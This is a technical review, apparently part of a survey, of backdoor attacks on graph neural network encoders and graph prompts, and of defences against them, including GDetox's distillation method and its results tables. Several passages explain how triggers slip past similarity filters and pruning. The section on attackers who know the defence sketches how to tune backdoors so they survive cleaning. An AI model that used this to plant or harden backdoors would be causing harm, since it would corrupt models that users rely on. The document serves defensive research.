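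Luo and colleagues argue that a fixed trigger becomes easier to detect when the attacker uses it in different domains, because typical features vary between them. GFM-BA avoids this by adapting each trigger to its victim. Its generator can easily pass a similarity filter with a low threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so a filter with this threshold accepts features that are almost unrelated.

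Xue and colleagues report that DTGBA, which connects only its closest trigger node to the victim, still performs acceptably after pruning, and that DTGBA++ withstands pruning better. The trigger nodes contain natural text, which also makes them harder to detect as outliers than nodes with arbitrary feature values.

Song and colleagues argue that similarity filters would fail against Krait, but they don't test them. One of their reasons is that GNNGuard is slow, which doesn't affect whether it would catch the trigger. Another is that Jaccard similarity needs features that are 0 or 1, while many prompt methods first compress the features. A defender could use cosine similarity instead, as Lyu and colleagues did.

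Two other defences were tested on the transfer from CiteSeer to Cora. GNN-SVD keeps only the ten strongest components of the pattern of connections in each neighbourhood, and NoisyGNN adds random noise to features or embeddings.

| Krait trigger, one-to-one attack | No defence | GNN-SVD | Noise in features | Noise in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Interact | 62.2% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 63.6% |
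| Modify | 59.6% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

In the all-to-one attack, the ASR stayed at 100% throughout. When GNN-SVD keeps ten components, it can't change a neighbourhood of ten or fewer nodes, so this setting was probably too weak for small neighbourhoods. Song and colleagues suggest that the defences sometimes strengthen the attack, but judging by the percentages, each run had only about 45 test nodes. The largest increase, from 59.6% to 64.0%, corresponds to two nodes.

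### Removing the edges that matter most

A filter can also rank edges by how much they affect the prediction, regardless of similarity. Sui and colleagues used GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates how much each edge influenced a GNN's prediction, to find and remove the most important edges of nodes triggered by GRBA. On Cora this reduced the ASR from 72.3% to 8.1%, while removing the same number of random edges reduced it only to 69.3%.

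Pruning important edges can also harm clean nodes, since they have important edges too and the user doesn't know which nodes carry triggers. E-SAGE, a defence that repeatedly prunes edges based on explanations of their importance, left GRBA with an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.7% on Cora and lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 71.5%. A small learned filter that scores nodes and edges did better, with an ASR of 7.4%, but accuracy still fell to 73.2%. Most users wouldn't accept losing ten points of accuracy to prevent an attack that may never happen.

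### How GDetox cleans an encoder

GDetox (*IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, 2026) changes the encoder instead of its inputs. It uses knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Defences for image models already use distillation this way, and Zhang and colleagues note that it easily weakens the image attack SSL-Backdoor.

The first stage makes the teacher from a copy of the suspect encoder. GDetox trains this copy on the user's clean graph without labels, with the loss

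$$L_{\text{teacher}} = L_{\text{con}}(G_1, G_2) + \lambda L_{\text{con}}(G_1, G_{\text{adv}})$$

The first term is an ordinary contrastive loss on two randomly altered views. The second uses an adversarial view, $G_{\text{adv}}$, which the defender makes by repeatedly adjusting features and edges in the direction that most increases the contrastive loss. By default, each feature can change by up to 0.5, and edge changes are limited to 10% of the total number of edges. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. The teacher thus learns to give a node a similar embedding even after a harmful change to its features or neighbours, which should make it less sensitive to triggers.

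In the second stage, the teacher stays fixed and the original backdoored encoder becomes the student. GDetox compares their hidden layers through "attention maps". These have nothing to do with graph attention networks. For node $v$ in layer $l$, the value is

$$a^l_v = \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}} \sum_i \left|h^l_{v,i}\right|^p$$

where $h^l_{v,i}$ is the $i$-th number in the node's hidden vector, $d_v$ is its number of neighbours, $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours in the graph, and $p$ is 2. The defender scales each layer's list of values to length 1 and trains the student to reduce the distance between its list and the teacher's.

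For example, suppose a graph has two nodes, A with four neighbours and B with two (ignoring the neighbours' own values):

| | Hidden vector of A | Hidden vector of B | Attention values | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Student | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 4) | (0.45, 0.89) |

The distance is 0.32, and training would reduce the student's unusually strong response to B. But the map only records how strongly a layer responds to a node. If the student's vector for B were (0, 2), the map would match the teacher's perfectly even though the two vectors point in different directions.

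A second loss therefore compares the final embeddings. It comes from Barlow Twins, a method of self-supervised learning, and uses a matrix $C$ whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across nodes, between dimension $i$ of the teacher's embeddings and dimension $j$ of the student's:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \mu \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first part makes matching dimensions agree, and the second discourages different dimensions from repeating the same information. Sui and colleagues print the formula without the squares, which would reward strongly negative correlations, so the omission is probably a typo. The second stage minimises the attention loss plus 0.5 times this loss.

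### Why copying class scores fails

Distillation more commonly trains the student to copy the teacher's class scores. Sui and colleagues argue that this fails because the labelled data needed to produce the scores pull the target class closer to the backdoor's features. Copying scores also provides little training signal for changing the encoder, because a good backdoor has little effect on clean inputs, and so the teacher and the backdoored student already give similar scores on the user's data.

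An ablation on GCBA compares the alternatives. Each cell shows the rise in ASR relative to full GDetox, then the change in clean accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Change to GDetox | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy class scores instead | +46.2 / −5.6 | +36.5 / −8.3 | +41.4 / −2.7 | +34.5 / −11.0 |
| No attention alignment | +34.3 / −1.5 | +51.6 / −3.6 | +67.3 / −1.4 | +31.2 / −2.8 |
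| No Barlow Twins loss | +8.1 / −7.1 | +7.5 / −10.9 | +18.7 / +1.0 | −0.6 / −23.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned teacher | +11.4 / −3.8 | +12.0 / −4.8 | +16.5 / +0.1 | +9.2 / −2.6 |

Attention alignment does most of the cleaning, while the Barlow Twins loss mainly preserves accuracy.

The reason the alignment works is less clear. In the Cora test with GCBA, the teacher still had an ASR of 59.7%, but the student that imitated it had an ASR of 0.4%. Imitating a teacher with a working backdoor shouldn't, by itself, produce a clean student. Perhaps matching the teacher's behaviour on clean nodes allows the student's response to triggers to change, but Sui and colleagues don't test this.

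### Results on seven attacks

Sui and colleagues tested GDetox against seven attacks on four node classification and four graph classification datasets, and compared it with four other defences. Only two of the attacks, GCBA and GRBA, were designed for self-supervised learning. Three of the others came from supervised training but leave labels unchanged, and two, GTA and BadGraph, normally change them. So the tests provide somewhat less evidence about backdoors designed for contrastive encoders than one might expect from seven attacks.

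The table gives the results for GCBA and GRBA on node classification, with DShield, the strongest rival, for comparison.

| Attack and dataset | ASR before | ASR, DShield | ASR, GDetox | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBA, Cora | 88.2% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| GCBA, CiteSeer | 88.3% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 72.9% | 72.3% |
| GCBA, PubMed | 81.6% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
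| GCBA, Flickr | 59.3% | 6.9% | 1.1% | 51.1% | 50.7% |
| GRBA, Cora | 72.3% | 6.6% | 2.2% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| GRBA, CiteSeer | 83.4% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 74.7% | 74.2% |
| GRBA, PubMed | 78.0% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| GRBA, Flickr | 38.9% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 50.9% | 50.4% |

Across all the main tests, the ASR after cleaning was below 4% and accuracy fell by less than two points. On a much larger citation network, the two stages took only about two and a half minutes in total and cut GRBA's ASR from 72.0% to 2.9%.

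GDetox needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With 1% of the data, GRBA's attack success rate was 11.7% on Cora and 10.7% on Flickr. In the node tests, the clean data came from the same graph as the poisoned pretraining data, which probably helps. GDetox still worked in the graph-classification tests, which used different datasets for pretraining and adaptation.

The low success rates make it unclear how Sui and colleagues count successes. On IMDB-B, which has two classes, accuracy after cleaning was 65% to 68%, but the ASR was only 1% to 2%. About a third of graphs therefore get the wrong label without any trigger. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier with these results would have to recognise nearly every graph outside the target class and only about a third of those inside it. Either the classifiers strongly favour the non-target class, or the ASR excludes graphs that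 already get the target label without the trigger. In the second case, the ASR would be closer to a flipping rate, and the results would still be good. Before cleaning, the ASR was 39% to 44%, which is not far above the ordinary error rate. If it includes every graph that gets the target label, those attacks may hardly have worked even before cleaning.

Another concern is that Sui and colleagues measured the ASR for many settings and chose the ones with the best results, but a real defender can't measure the ASR without knowing the trigger. With GCBA on Cora, the ASR ranged from 0.4% to 35.1% depending on the weights of the two distillation losses, and the default weights gave the lowest value. This doesn't matter much if the defaults work well on other encoders, and the results on seven attacks are encouraging, but someone with an unusual graph would have no reliable way to check that they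 do.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of these tests involves an attacker who anticipates GDetox and tries to evade it. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design triggers whose attention maps resemble those of clean inputs, and they propose further defences as future work.

More directly, the attacker could run GDetox on their own copy of the encoder, search for triggers that still work after cleaning, and then adjust the backdoored encoder to strengthen them. The attacker wouldn't have the user's exact data, but could collect similar papers. TGPA already uses much the same method to prepare its backdoor for fine-tuning. No one has yet tried this against GDetox, so the 4% ASR applies only to attackers who don't expect the encoder to be cleaned.

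### When the encoder is already clean

GDetox removes a planted link between a trigger and an embedding. GCBA's natural backdoor and GFM-BA plant no such link, and Sui and colleagues did not test GDetox against either. GDetox might still help, since it changes the weights for which the attacker optimised the trigger. This may not be enough on Cora. The natural triggers of Zhang and colleagues transferred well there between encoders trained with different contrastive methods, and those encoders probably differ more than an encoder does before and after GDetox.

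The adversarial training in the first stage is more promising because it teaches the encoder to resist harmful changes whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The user also keeps the cleaned weights private, so the attacker can't easily search them for a new trigger. A useful experiment would measure natural triggers before and after cleaning, then let the attacker search again with access to the new weights.

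Research on image encoders also treats planted backdoors and adversarial examples as separate problems. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) removes planted backdoors, while *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) defends public encoders against adversarial examples. The second kind of defence is more relevant to natural triggers, although attaching a trigger node to a graph is quite different from making a small change to an image.

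### When the prompt carries the backdoor

Cleaning the encoder would leave the malicious prompt of TGPA or DTGBA in place. Cleaning might disrupt the backdoor by changing the embeddings that the prompt acts on, but it could also disrupt the prompt's legitimate function.

GDetox can't clean a prompt directly because it aligns hidden layers, and a GraphPrompt prompt is a single vector with none. A defender could treat the encoder and prompt as one network and adjust only the prompt, but would still need a teacher. Training a new prompt on clean data would provide one, but that prompt could already replace the malicious one.

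Song and colleagues suggest precautions against Krait but no tested defence. They advise service providers to check where prompts come from, to prefer automatically generated prompts over suspicious handmade ones, and to prevent users from creating several prompts for arbitrary groups of nodes. The last measure would block the Interact and Modify versions of the attack, which train a trigger alongside the ordinary prompt.

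They also suggest watching for nodes that the model classifies with unusually high confidence, because the trigger often makes predictions nearly certain. But most clean nodes in their tests also had confidence close to 1, so an alarm based on confidence alone would constantly raise false alarms. In their plots of the embeddings, poisoned nodes tended to gather at the edges of classes. They propose combining the two signs, but give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for doing so.
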